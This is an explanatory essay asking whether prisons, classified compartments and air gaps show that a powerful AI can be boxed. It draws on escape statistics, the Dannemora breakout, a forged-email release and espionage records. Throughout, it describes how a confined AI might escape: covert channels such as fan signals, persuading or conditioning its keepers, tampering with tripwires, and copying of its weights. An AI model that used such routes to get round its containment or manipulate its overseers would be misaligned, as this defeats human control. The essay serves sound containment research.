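# Whether confining people in prisons and secrets in classified facilities tells us if an AI can be boxed

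## What is AI boxing, and why compare it with prisons and secret facilities?

AI boxing means running a powerful AI system inside a barrier that limits what it can reach and who it can talk to. The discussion site LessWrong describes a boxed AI as one that can interact with the outside world only through limited communication with a human liaison. Researchers also use the terms "AI containment" and "AI confinement". *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the terms as synonyms.

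No one has long experience of boxing powerful AI systems, but people have long imprisoned other people, kept state secrets and cut sensitive computers off from outside networks. Writers on AI have drawn on that experience for decades, mostly in a sentence or two and to support a view they already held. How much it can tell us about boxing an AI depends on what the box consists of and what it is for.

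### The parts of a box

The barrier is whatever stops the system from acting directly on the world. The simplest is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that keeps the software inside it away from the rest of the machine. A stricter barrier might be a separate computer with no network connection, in a locked room. The permitted channel is the route the designers leave open on purpose, such as a screen on which an operator reads the system's answers. The keeper is a person who can release the system or open another channel for it. Monitoring includes logs, as well as automatic checks called tripwires that shut the system down if its behaviour looks dangerous. Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, define the whole arrangement by its function, which is to prevent, detect or otherwise control what passes between an AI and people.

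Boxing an AI is difficult mostly because of the channel between the system and the outside world. Dobrev (2018), in *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project*, thinks a cage with no input or output would be perfectly safe, because a system that knows nothing of an outside world cannot aim at anything in it. But people want the system to forecast the weather or stock prices, or to wash the dishes, and each of these tasks means letting it into our world. Even watching the system gives it some influence on the watcher.

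Other openings are accidental. A covert channel carries information even though nobody designed it to. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send hidden signals in Morse code.

Boxing an AI therefore takes more than disconnecting it from the network. Babcock and colleagues point out that physical disconnection does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from tampering, and that a system might leave a dormant copy of itself in the hardware. Their container also has internal barriers, so that the AI can't disable its tripwires or find out what they are.

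### Why build something that needs a box

Boxing makes sense only for people who want something from an AI while they still distrust it. If they wanted nothing from it, they could leave it unbuilt or keep it only as a file on a switched-off disk, and it would need no box.

Developers may want to box an AI so that they can test it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, expect prudent teams to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at about human level across most mental tasks) before using it. Testing such a system may itself be dangerous, and nobody can settle whether a test is safe by running it, so the system needs a container. In their 2017 paper they concede that containment is "not a long-term solution", which makes this kind of box closer to custody before trial than to a life sentence. They see it as a place to develop systems with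 better properties, such as corrigibility, meaning that a system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them.

People may also want answers. An "Oracle AI" is a confined system that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rates such a system as strictly safer than an AI that can act freely. The paper also warns that the people reading the answers are still vulnerable to traps, dependence on the machine, and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access.

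How often people ask matters as well. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, supposes that each use of an oracle carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error. Over 1,000 questions the chance of no such error is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 90 percent. Over a billion questions it is effectively zero. The number of boxes works the same way. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes to keep many superintelligences in isolation from one another, and concedes that this raises the overall risk of at least one escape. If each of twenty boxes had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18 percent. (The proposal leaves the engineering of the boxes out of its scope, which is a large thing to leave out.)

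Few of these writers expect a box to permanently hold a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) reports general agreement that restricting what such a system can do is at best a temporary measure. Turchin would use boxes only on systems below that level. So it is more useful to ask whether a box can hold a system of a particular ability for a limited period and a limited number of uses than to ask whether an AI can be boxed.

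### Three kinds of confinement

Prisons, secret compartments and air gaps all stop something from crossing a boundary, but they differ in what they stop and who is trying to get it across.

A prison physically confines a person, and that person is the adversary. In intelligence work, a compartment is a set of classified information open only to named people who need it for their jobs. The information can't try to escape, so the adversaries are outsiders who want it and insiders who misuse their authorised access. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected computer or network and the outside. Its designers are mostly trying to keep attackers out.

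| | What it confines | Who the adversary is | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | A person's body | The prisoner, sometimes with help from staff or from friends outside | The prisoner is out without lawful authority |
| Compartment | Information | Outsiders who want it, and disloyal insiders | Someone outside the named group has the information |
| Air gap | Traffic between a network and the outside | Attackers, usually on the outside | Hostile code gets in, or data gets out |
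| AI box | A running system and the files that make it up | The system itself, and anyone who wants a copy | The system acts outside through an unapproved route, a copy leaves, or a keeper unwittingly carries out its plan |

Prison escapes are also easier to detect and reverse than leaks of secrets. A headcount reveals that a prisoner is missing, and the police can recapture him. If someone photographs a classified document and leaves the original in the safe, the leak may go unnoticed, and nobody can take the information back once a foreign government has it.

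A boxed AI resembles both a prisoner and a classified secret. If it is an agent, a system that pursues goals over many steps, it can study the routine, bargain with the staff and behave well until it has an opportunity to escape, as prisoners do. Like a secret, it can also be copied. Its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A thief could copy the file while the original kept answering questions in its box, so checking that the AI was still there would not reveal the theft. A bribed employee could make the copy even if the AI had no wish to leave.

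An air gap usually protects a computer from attackers outside it, but a boxed AI may itself be the attacker, inside the barrier from the first day and with time to look for flaws. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software vulnerabilities for the common sandboxing and virtualisation products (virtualisation runs one computer as a program inside another). They found that every major product they checked had had critical flaws within the previous two years, mostly discovered by humans, and that new ones were still appearing at a rate that implied many more.

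So no single human practice is the right model for boxing an AI. A laboratory could watch its AI as closely as the best prisons watch their inmates, and an employee could still steal the weights on a storage drive.

### Where the comparison came from

The technical precursor of AI boxing was a problem about ordinary software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading anything it shouldn't. The problem is how to stop it from sending its owner the data he does give it.

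Lampson listed ways a program could leak data to its owner. The program could store the data until its owner next called it, or write the data to a file that the owner can read. It could encode the data in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could open and close a shared file in a pattern, while a second program repeatedly checked whether the file was free and so read one bit at a time. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program could read the message from changes in the machine's performance. That last channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson observed that a suitable code would get the message through as long as the effect on performance was not zero.

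Total isolation, in which the confined program can't call any other program, would stop every leak. Lampson judged it "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. His alternative was a trusted supervisor program that finds every channel and lets the customer dictate what goes into each one or, less ambitiously, limits how much can leak. He admitted that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and noted that such leaks generally leave no sign. However, his problem is closer to espionage than to a prison break, because someone outside wrote the program and is waiting for its message.

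The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could hold superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, if a master takes one minute to read a message, the prisoner has almost two years to prepare the next.

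The scenario is vivid, but it is only an illustration. It assumes that the masters keep asking for advice and acting on it, and it doesn't specify what the advice would be. Speed is also of little help against a master who never follows advice. The scenario does identify the permitted channel as the weak point, as Lampson's paper had suggested with its example of the bill.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered growing AI inside a simulated world from which no information could leak. He concluded that a leakproof simulation would be impossible or pointless, because observing it lets information out. Information must not leak in either, since a system with access to human writing could work out what would persuade its observers. He still thought the method was worth using on early systems. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) restated Chalmers's problem as the "Artificial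 Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol meant to delay the harm from AI while people enjoyed its benefits.

The two papers with Babcock and Kramar then treated boxing as a security engineering problem. They cover what attacks to expect and how to combine dissimilar barriers so that one bug does not open them all. They also discuss a risk from the keepers: if a container is too annoying to work in, some researcher will break a vital part of it to get the day's work done.

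### Two opposite conclusions

The hopeful argument for boxing an AI starts from the fact that prisons work. They hold determined people, some of them smarter than their guards, and few escape. Walls have no intelligence at all and still help hold them, so a keeper does not need to be as intelligent as the captive.

A good version of the prison comparison comes from a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, in a thread that Byzantine Laser opened as *The AI Box Experiment*. In AI-box role-plays, one player poses as an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. A user named Arenamontanus offered real prisoners as a counterexample. Presumably plenty of prisoners argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because they face a system with rules and sanctions instead of one person who can let them out. Byzantine Laser added that a friendly guard on the cell block would still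 have to get the prisoner past the guard at the front door. Another user remarked that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without having the power to release them. Arenamontanus left open whether any of this would work against a machine.

The pessimistic argument starts from the fact that prisons fail. Dobrev compares prisoners of increasing intelligence. A lion will never work out a simple latch, an ape will, and human inmates escape "every now and then" even from the highest-security prisons. A human guarded by apes would presumably escape more easily still. But intelligence is not the only difference between these prisoners, since humans also have friends outside and share a language with their guards. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper about the danger of messages from aliens, has a section headed "There is no perfect prison",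 in which an imprisoned AI talks at night to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. The paper concludes that even well-designed boxes are useless. This is much more pessimistic than the Oxford paper on oracles, which treats confinement as leaky but better than nothing.

In *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, Chris Said (2023) makes the fullest use of a real prisoner. He is answering people who ask how software stuck inside a computer could do any damage. The Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo kept running the Sinaloa cartel from prison through surrogates, bribed "nearly everyone" there, and eventually escaped. The bribes and surrogates matter more here than the escape, because they show a prisoner exerting power through other people while still confined.

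Said then compares the security of El Chapo's prison with that of current AI systems. The prison let El Chapo talk to only a few people outside, while anyone on the internet can talk to an AI. Inmates could not read the internet, but AI systems have read almost all of it, which Chalmers had advised against. El Chapo also could not be copied, whereas anyone can copy a model whose developer has published the weights. Said wants AI security to be at least as strong as that of the American supermax prison in Colorado.

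He calls his example an existence proof and does not claim to know how likely the AI version is. The example is also evidence that confinement can work, because when he wrote, the Colorado prison was holding the same man the Mexican prison had failed to control. The prisoner's talents had presumably not changed much, so a good deal of the difference must lie in the prison.

Both camps are trying to forecast whether a box will contain an AI, and an anecdote is almost no help in either direction. A forecast needs a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a defined group over a defined exposure, such as escapes per 1,000 prisoner-years. "Every now and then" is too vague to serve as one. The forecast also needs some reason to think that an AI belongs in the same group as the prisoners, and Vinge uses his million-to-one ratio to deny that it does.

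Prison escapes can help engineers design a better box even if nobody knows how often they happen. If inmates get out by corrupting the officer who holds the keys, an AI laboratory can separate the people who talk to the system from the people who can release it. A measure may not carry over if it works only because guards fear dismissal or prisoners fear a longer sentence, but an engineer can check each measure for this separately. Engineers can also borrow measures from other fields. Turchin took his layers of defence from nuclear power plants, where passive safety comes first, then active monitoring, then physical barriers, then plans for limiting the damage outside. Prisons are more useful for learning how to stop a captive from corrupting staff, a problem that reactors don't pose.

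## How often do people get out of prison, and who or what lets them out?

England and Wales keep counts that can supply a base rate for how often people get out of prison. In the year to March 2026, nobody escaped from inside a prison there. Fourteen prisoners escaped while staff were moving or guarding them outside the walls, 78 walked out of open prisons, and prisons released 192 people by mistake. These totals come from the Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), where HMPPS stands for His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service.

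These are quite different failures. The definitions below follow the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), and the last column gives the number of prisoners, journeys or releases from which each count is drawn, where there is one.

| Way out | What it means | Year to March 2026 | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from prison | The prisoner breaches the secure perimeter of a closed prison, or tricks staff into releasing him | 0 | about 87,000 prisoners |
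| Escape from a contractor's escort | He gets away from private guards on a journey or at court | 11 | 589,420 journeys |
| Escape from a prison escort | He gets away from prison staff outside the prison | 3 | no figure |
| Abscond | He leaves an open prison, where no barrier or guard stands in his way | 78 | no figure |
| Failure to return | He is not back from temporary release by midnight on the due date | 51 | 404,005 releases |
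| Release in error | Staff free someone they should have kept, and nobody deliberately caused the mistake | 192 | no figure |

The ministry's rates for other incidents imply an average of about 87,000 prisoners, so the 14 escapes come to roughly 0.16 per 1,000 prisoner-years. The ministry doesn't count an escape if officers catch the prisoner within 15 minutes of his getting over the wall and he has committed no offence in the meantime.

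Escapes from inside prisons were also rare in earlier years, with no more than four in any year since the one ending in March 2005. The service puts a prisoner in Category A if his escape would be highly dangerous to the public, the police or the state, and says it aims to make escape impossible for this group. Two Category A prisoners have escaped in 29 years, counting escapes during journeys as well as from prisons.

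Journeys are riskier than time inside the prison. Handcuffs, a locked van and a few guards replace the prison wall, and the prisoner passes through courts and hospitals not designed to hold him. Even so, prisoners escaped on only about one contractor journey in 54,000 over the year, and the rate has stayed below one in 30,000 since the series began in 2013. Contractors made fewer than seven journeys per prisoner that year, a small part of anyone's time in custody, yet every escape happened either on one of those journeys or during an escort by prison staff.

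Prisons also let people out on purpose. Towards the end of a sentence, a prisoner may get temporary release to find work or see his family. About one in 7,900 of these releases ended with the prisoner failing to return. The others came back without a barrier to force them. The prisons had picked people they expected to return, and those people could lose their release date if they didn't.

Open prisons rely on much the same hold over prisoners, but it works less well. Among prisoners serving time for theft, there were 112 absconds for every 1,000 held in open prisons, compared with 41 for those serving time for robbery. Total absconds still fell from 1,301 in the year to March 2004 to 57 in the year to March 2025, before rising to 78.

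### Releases in error

The prisons freed almost fourteen prisoners by mistake for every one who escaped. Staff misplace a warrant, miscalculate a sentence, fail to act on a notice recalling someone to custody, or make a mistake at the final discharge. The ministry does not count cases where a prison correctly followed an order that a court had drawn up wrongly, so the total understates how often the justice system as a whole releases the wrong person.

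Prisons don't always know when they have released someone by mistake. For the year to March 2025, the ministry had recorded 258 releases in error by its cut-off in early June, but 54 more came to light later, bringing the total to 312. About one in six were therefore still unrecorded more than two months after the year ended. The count for the year to March 2026 is also rising, from 179 in April, according to HMPPS's *Releases in Error, England and Wales* (2026), to 192 by July. Comparing 192 with 312 exaggerates the improvement, because errors from the later year have had less time to come to light. The like-for-like comparison is with 258, which gives a fall of 26 percent.

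A headcount reveals an escape within hours, but it does not reveal that a prisoner was released in error, because the same faulty records that led staff to free him also list him as properly released. An independent review by Dame Lynne Owens found only a limited understanding of how much risk these releases pose.

None of these mistakes needs an adversary. A prison would make them with the most docile inmates in the world.

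If staff believe that a prisoner used deception to get released, for example by posing as another inmate, the ministry records an escape. If nobody detects the deception, the ministry records the release as an error or doesn't record it at all.

### The American record

American figures are older and rougher. Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, combined annual surveys from 1988 to 1998 with 88 newspaper accounts, because nobody kept escape records in a standard form. He estimated that about 1.4 percent of prisoners escaped each year and that about 3 percent escaped at some point in their sentence.

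That is nearly ninety times the English rate of escapes, but much of the gap comes from different definitions of escape. In Culp's data, 88.5 percent of escapes were from minimum-security facilities, and England would count many of those as absconds. Without the minimum-security escapes, the rate is about 1.6 per 1,000 prisoners a year, which is still ten times the recent English figure, though the data come from another country and a generation earlier. Culp also found that the escape rate was slowly falling while the number of prisoners rose.

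The federal system shows the same pattern. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Escape Offenses* (2023) covers people sentenced for escape in federal court, 89 percent of whom had left a halfway house, a supervised hostel for people near the end of a sentence. Their median time at large was one month, and about a quarter already had a conviction for escape. The sample leaves out people who escaped and were never caught.

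Two studies of recapture avoid that problem. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the criminologist Jeff Mellow and his co-authors examined 503 escapes by 611 inmates from 398 American facilities in 2009, and the authorities captured more than 92 percent of the inmates. Peterson (2024), in *Catch 'em if you can*, followed 610 escapees from prisons and jails (jails mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences) and found that the authorities recaptured over 91 percent within a year, and that very few stayed free for more than a few days.

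These are almost certainly the same escapes, so the second figure does not independently confirm the first. Peterson's dataset also came from a search of open sources, which will favour escapes that somebody thought worth reporting. At Culp's rate, there would be 14,000 escapes a year for every million prisoners, so a dataset of about 610 must be missing a great many people who quietly walked away.

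It may also be missing the escapees who stayed free. Peterson found that people who walked away from non-secure facilities were less likely to be recaptured than people who broke out of secure ones, and that they stayed out longer. This is probably because the police search less hard for someone who leaves a hostel a few weeks before the end of his sentence.

The English figures show less success at recapture. Four of the 14 escapees and 30 of the 78 absconders were still at large after 30 days. Even so, recapturing prisoners makes up for much of the weakness in their confinement, which recovering a copied file could not do.

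Mellow and his co-authors also found that escapes often followed bad news, such as a refusal of parole, a new charge or a transfer to a stricter prison. Many escapes were opportunistic, and most of the planned ones followed simple plans. The statistics therefore include few determined planners, which matters a lot if a confined AI would be one.

Physical barriers sometimes fail. In May 2025, ten inmates of a New Orleans jail, most of them awaiting trial, got out of cells with faulty locks. They pulled another cell door off its track, ripped out a toilet and left through the hole behind it. The authorities didn't recapture the last of them until October.

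### Prisons meant to be escape-proof

Alcatraz, on an island in San Francisco Bay, held federal prisoners from 1934 to 1963. The Federal Bureau of Prisons counts 36 men who took part in 14 escape attempts there. The authorities caught 23 and shot six dead, and two drowned. The Bureau lists the other five as missing and presumed drowned, and on that basis says that no one ever succeeded.

The presumption that the missing prisoners drowned is reasonable, but the official record of no successful escapes depends on it. In December 1962 a prisoner named John Paul Scott swam to the mainland. Several teenagers found him on the rocks near Fort Point, by the Golden Gate Bridge. He was taken to the Presidio hospital and then back to Alcatraz, so he is counted among the 23 who were caught. The official record didn't change because he got no further than the rocks.

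ADX Florence, the Colorado supermax that Said proposed as a standard for AI security, opened in 1994, and no one is known to have escaped from it. Its prisoners spend most of the day alone in their cells, so they have few chances to cooperate with one another or befriend an officer. But it holds only a few hundred men at a time, which adds up to roughly 10,000 prisoner-years over three decades. The prisons of England and Wales account for more than eight times as many in a single year.

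A perfect record can also hide a badly run prison. State officials said that nobody had ever escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York.

### Dannemora, 2015

On the night of 5 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton prison through a manhole in a village street. New York's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, spent a year investigating how they did it. Her investigators questioned more than 170 witnesses, including Sweat, whom the police had shot and recaptured.

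KREM's *5 ways inmates escaped 'Little Siberia' prison* (2016) gives the fullest account of her findings. Matt and Sweat worked in the prison tailor shop under a civilian supervisor, Joyce Mitchell. Mitchell's colleagues already thought she was easy on inmates, and her superiors had worried about putting her there, but they were short of staff. She brought the two men food and baked them cookies. She and Matt then began a sexual relationship. Matt also arranged for Sweat to write her love letters, and Sweat kept writing them after the prison removed him from the shop.

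The requests grew along with the relationship. Sweat remembered Matt telling him, "She'll bring us whatever we want." Mitchell brought in workout gloves, for which Matt gave her a painting of her dogs, then glasses with built-in lights, and then hacksaw blades. She eventually agreed to drive the getaway car, in a plan that included murdering her husband. She backed out of driving, and the two men had to set off on foot.

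Gene Palmer, who had been a corrections officer for 27 years, called himself a go-to guy for the prisoners. He liked Matt's and Sweat's artwork and took at least ten paintings and three drawings. In exchange, he gave them art supplies, walked Matt around the metal detectors, warned him of possible cell searches and helped the pair get neighbouring cells. He also let them onto the catwalk behind the cells, where the wiring ran, and delivered a package of frozen meat from Mitchell with tools hidden inside.

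Palmer apparently didn't know that the two men planned to break out. Fox News' *Arrested prison guard says he supplied tools, food* describes a statement in which he denied knowing, and investigators said they had no reason to think otherwise. In return for his favours, the prisoners gave him, among other things, tips about illegal activity elsewhere in the prison, which were useful in his job (UPI, 2015). An officer who trades small favours for good information can easily believe that he controls the relationship.

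Mitchell knowingly joined the plan, at least for a while, and Palmer carried out parts of it without knowing it existed. Neither could have released the prisoners, so the escape still needed months of digging that nobody noticed.

Sweat did most of the work. In the early evening, while other inmates were eating or at recreation, the two men cut through the steel at the back of their cells. Sweat covered his hole with the piece he had cut out, then taped and painted over it. At night he went down into the tunnels under the prison and returned by 4 a.m. to wash and sleep a little. He found an eight-pound sledgehammer that workmen had left behind. In May the prison shut off its steam heating, which opened a route through the pipes.

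He spent about 85 nights out of his cell. Officers should have made more than 400 bed checks in that time, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* (2016). WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) reports Scott's conclusion that a single proper check would have ended the escape at once. In March, officers searched Matt's cell, which was about 48 square feet, and missed an 18½-by-14½-inch hole in the back wall.

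If each check had independently had only a 1 percent chance of catching Sweat, four hundred checks would have caught him with a probability of about 98 percent. Even sloppy checks should therefore have worked, but for practical purposes the checks weren't happening. Sweat also improved his odds by staying in on nights when he didn't know the guards on duty. For the escape itself, the two men picked the shift of a guard who did not make late-night rounds, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*.

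Other defences had lapsed in the same way. Officers at the front gate did not search the bags employees brought in, so the blades got through. Prison officials had looked into Mitchell's relationship with Sweat as early as February 2015, before most of the digging, but did not interview the relevant witnesses.

Clinton's bag searches, headcounts and cell searches seem to be the kind of dissimilar barriers that Babcock and colleagues wanted for an AI container, but they all depended on staff carrying out a tedious routine. As far as anyone knew, no one had ever escaped from the prison, and that record probably made the staff more careless.

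Mitchell received a sentence of up to seven years and Palmer six months. A Border Patrol agent shot Matt dead on 26 June, and a state trooper captured Sweat two days later, after a search that had grown to more than 1,000 officers. The state replaced the prison's leadership, searched cells aggressively and inspected the tunnels. Even so, the Inspector General was investigating Clinton again within three years. BTPM (2018) reported that an improper relationship in 2017 between an inmate and another civilian worker there had prompted the investigation.

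### An escape by email

Neil Moore got out of Wandsworth prison in London with the help of a fake web domain, without cutting anything or befriending anyone. He was 28 and on remand (in custody before trial) for fraud. Using an illicit mobile phone, he registered a domain that resembled the court service's, under the address and telephone number of the Royal Courts of Justice. The real address ended in hmcts.gsi.gov.uk, and his ended in hmcts-gsi-gov-uk, the Ilford Recorder reported.

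Neil Moore, a prisoner at Wandsworth, posed as a senior court clerk and emailed instructions for his own bail to the prison's custody inbox. Staff released him on 10 March 2014. According to Zeus News' *Wandsworth Prison escapee Neil Moore faked bail email*, the prison discovered the deception three days later, when his solicitors came to interview him and found him gone. He gave himself up after another three days, and a court later sentenced him to seven years.

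The forgery was good, but *Neil Moore* (Gander, 2015) reports that the message gave the court's name as "Southwalk" instead of "Southwark". A careful reader could have caught the error, and a telephone call to the court would have exposed the forgery.

The staff at Wandsworth were following their rules when they released Moore. They had received a bail order that appeared to come from a court, and the prison had no way of checking that it was genuine. Even a perfectly loyal guard would have let him out, so Moore did not have to persuade anyone to break the rules. Matt and Sweat did have to persuade Mitchell, and it took them months.

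This is the closest case in the prison record to an escape by text alone, although Moore first needed a phone he was not allowed to have. It is therefore more relevant to AI boxing than any escape by tunnel. But it is a single case, and nobody seems to have counted how many forged orders prisons receive and reject, so we can't say how often they work.

### How often do staff turn?

Official figures on corrupt staff cover only what investigators can prove. In *Prison Officers*, an answer to a parliamentary question, Richards (2026) gave the number of officers in England and Wales convicted of misconduct over an inappropriate relationship with a prisoner: none in 2020, three in 2021, five in 2022, 12 in 2023, six in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The service employs a little over 20,000 officers at these grades, so even the highest annual figure was less than one conviction per 1,000 officers. Proven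 cases in 2025 involved 22 prisoners, according to another answer from Richards.

Investigations are more common than convictions. Richards told Parliament in a separate answer that in the year to March 2025 the service completed investigations of 42 officers over alleged relationships with prisoners or former prisoners, and that 23 officers faced disciplinary charges. The number investigated has hardly changed since 2019/20, when it was 40. The rise in convictions may therefore be due more to tougher prosecution than to officers becoming less honest.

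The gap between suspicion and proof is wider for smuggling. Argar (2024), in *Prisons*, listed the cases that the service's anti-corruption unit had opened over staff carrying drugs into prisons, with 104 involving officers and 42 involving other staff in the second half of 2023. The tables show 19 arrests and three charges over the same six months, though the unit warned that its count of charges was probably much too low, that some investigations rested on thin intelligence, and that many remained unproven. The true number of corrupt staff lies somewhere between the number convicted and the number suspected.

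The Ministry of Justice has told Parliament that staff corruption is often "a result of conditioning and manipulation by prisoners". Conditioning means getting an officer used to small favours before asking for larger ones, as happened to Palmer. Training and seniority don't always prevent it. NWROCU's *Two Prison Officers Sentenced After Having A Relationship With Prisoner Brothers* (2026), a notice from a regional police unit that deals with organised crime, describes two officers who had relationships with prisoners at the same jail after thorough training on security and corruption. NWROCU also investigated a prison governor at Kirkham, in Lancashire, who received a prison sentence over her relationship with an inmate.

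None of this led to a breakout from inside an English or Welsh prison in the year to March 2026. A prisoner who wins over one officer can get drugs, company or a warning about searches, but the officer usually can't walk him out of the gate. Byzantine Laser made this point about the guard at the front door, and the figures support it. The Dannemora escape is the exception because so many other barriers had already lapsed.

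### Messages get out when prisoners don't

In the year when nobody broke out of an English or Welsh prison, staff found 15,375 mobile phones inside in 11,916 incidents, according to the digest. That is about one phone for every six prisoners. Staff also found 7,322 SIM cards. All of those phones had got past prison security, but the figures don't measure how many phones are in circulation at any moment, because more searching produces more finds.

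It is less clear how the phones got in. Staff bring in some of them. An older Ministry of Justice table lists only 71 employees who were dismissed, excluded, cautioned by police or convicted for smuggling between 2010 and 2017. That is about nine a year, though the table leaves out privately run prisons. Either most staff smuggling goes unpunished or most phones arrive by other routes, and probably both. Drones are one possible route, and staff recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the latest year.

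A phone lets a prisoner do much of what he could do if he were released. Moore used his to get out. SWROCU, the police unit for the south-west of England, investigated a case in which a prisoner used one to keep in touch with a prison tutor with whom he had an improper relationship. The Kirkham case began when detectives read messages that a prisoner there had exchanged with other members of an organised crime group on Encrochat, an encrypted phone network. El Chapo had done something similar on a larger scale when he ran his cartel from a cell.

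Prisons also struggle to monitor the communication they allow. Between 2002 and 2004, three men imprisoned at ADX Florence for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing wrote about 90 letters to Islamic extremists. A 2006 review by the US Justice Department's Inspector General, *The Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Mail for High-Risk Inmates*, found that the Bureau did not read all the mail of inmates on its own monitoring lists. The Bureau had too few translators for letters in foreign languages, and too few staff trained to tell whether a letter was suspicious.

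## How do secrets get out of intelligence compartments?

A classified document gets out of its compartment when someone copies it, carries it out or remembers its contents, and that person is usually someone the government has investigated and approved. Prisoners have reasons to corrupt the officers who work beside them, and can try to, but a document can't. The history of leaks therefore mostly shows how keepers fail when no captive is trying to influence them.

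### How a compartment works

The American system has the fullest public record. It puts several obstacles between a secret and the outside world, each guarding against a different failure.

Getting access to secrets begins with a clearance. Investigators check an applicant's history, and an adjudicator decides whether the person may see information classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. This should keep out people who are already disloyal, or whose debts, lies or foreign ties would make them easy to exploit.

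People also change after they are hired. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but since the early 2020s it has relied mostly on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of official records flag new problems. People still have to look into the alerts, and the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

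An employee may read a classified document only if he has a clearance and needs the document for his job. The second condition, known as need to know, limits how much any one disloyal employee can give away.

Each compartment of the most sensitive material, called sensitive compartmented information or SCI, has a list of people allowed to see it. Security officers brief each person in and remove the name when the job no longer requires access. After a leak, investigators can start with the list. Reports can still carry secrets to people who aren't on it, because they circulate more widely than the material behind them. A security manual from the Director of Central Intelligence (1995) therefore restricted the use of compartmented information about sources and methods in finished intelligence.

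The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 705, Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* requires every secure room that holds such information to meet the same physical and technical standards. Locks and alarms keep out burglars, soundproofing stops eavesdroppers, and a ban on personal phones prevents casual photography. These measures do little to stop an employee who reads a document at his desk from disclosing its contents after he goes home.

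Logs record who opened, printed or copied a file. They can expose someone misusing legitimate access, provided that somebody reads them.

Finally, a two-person rule prevents anyone from entering certain rooms or completing certain actions alone. Of these measures, it is aimed most directly at a keeper who has passed every check and turned bad anyway.

### Who spied, and for how long

The US Defense Department founded a research centre on personnel security in 1986, the year after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold cipher secrets to the Soviet Union. The centre keeps a database of American spies, compiled largely from news reports, books and court records. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used it to study 209 people. Most were spies in the ordinary sense, but some leaked to the press, broke export controls or worked as unregistered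 foreign agents.

Of the 207 spies whose route into espionage is known, 120 (58 percent) volunteered. The other 87 were recruited, 30 by friends or relatives and 57 (28 percent of the total) by a foreign intelligence service.

When they began, 35 of the 209 held a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI, 60 held Top Secret without it, 43 held a lower clearance and 62 held none. The status of the other nine is unknown. Of those without a clearance, 21 had an accomplice with access and ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. People can still remember secrets after they lose access to them. A retired Navy technician named Hoffman, for example, typed up submarine secrets from memory and left them on thumb drives in a hollow at the base of a tree for FBI agents posing as Russians.

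Other secrets got out through a contractor's rubbish. In 1985 Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed classified testimony for Congress. He had no clearance, but his job included tearing up secret papers and putting them in an alley dumpster. He took a stack of them home and offered it to the Soviets. The firm had lied to government auditors about its procedures.

An earlier edition, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, covered 150 people and compared them by how long they had spied. Adding up the figures in the later edition gives this comparison:

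| Length of spying | 2002 edition | 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 39 (26%) | 54 (26%) |
| Less than 1 year | 30 (20%) | 38 (18%) |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 49 (33%) | 61 (29%) |
| 5 years or more | 32 (21%) | 56 (27%) |

The people caught before they passed anything were mostly easy to catch. In the 2002 edition, all 39 were men, their median age was 24, and 36 had volunteered. One sailor, Michael Tobias, phoned the US Secret Service and offered to sell back the cryptographic cards he had stolen. Volunteers often approached a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies most likely to buy. In such cases, the secrets had often left the building before the FBI stopped the sale.

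The people who passed information were older than those caught in the attempt, with a median age of 34. They were also more likely to hold a Top Secret clearance or higher (60 percent, compared with 22 percent). In the 2017 data, more than a third of those who passed information kept doing so for at least five years.

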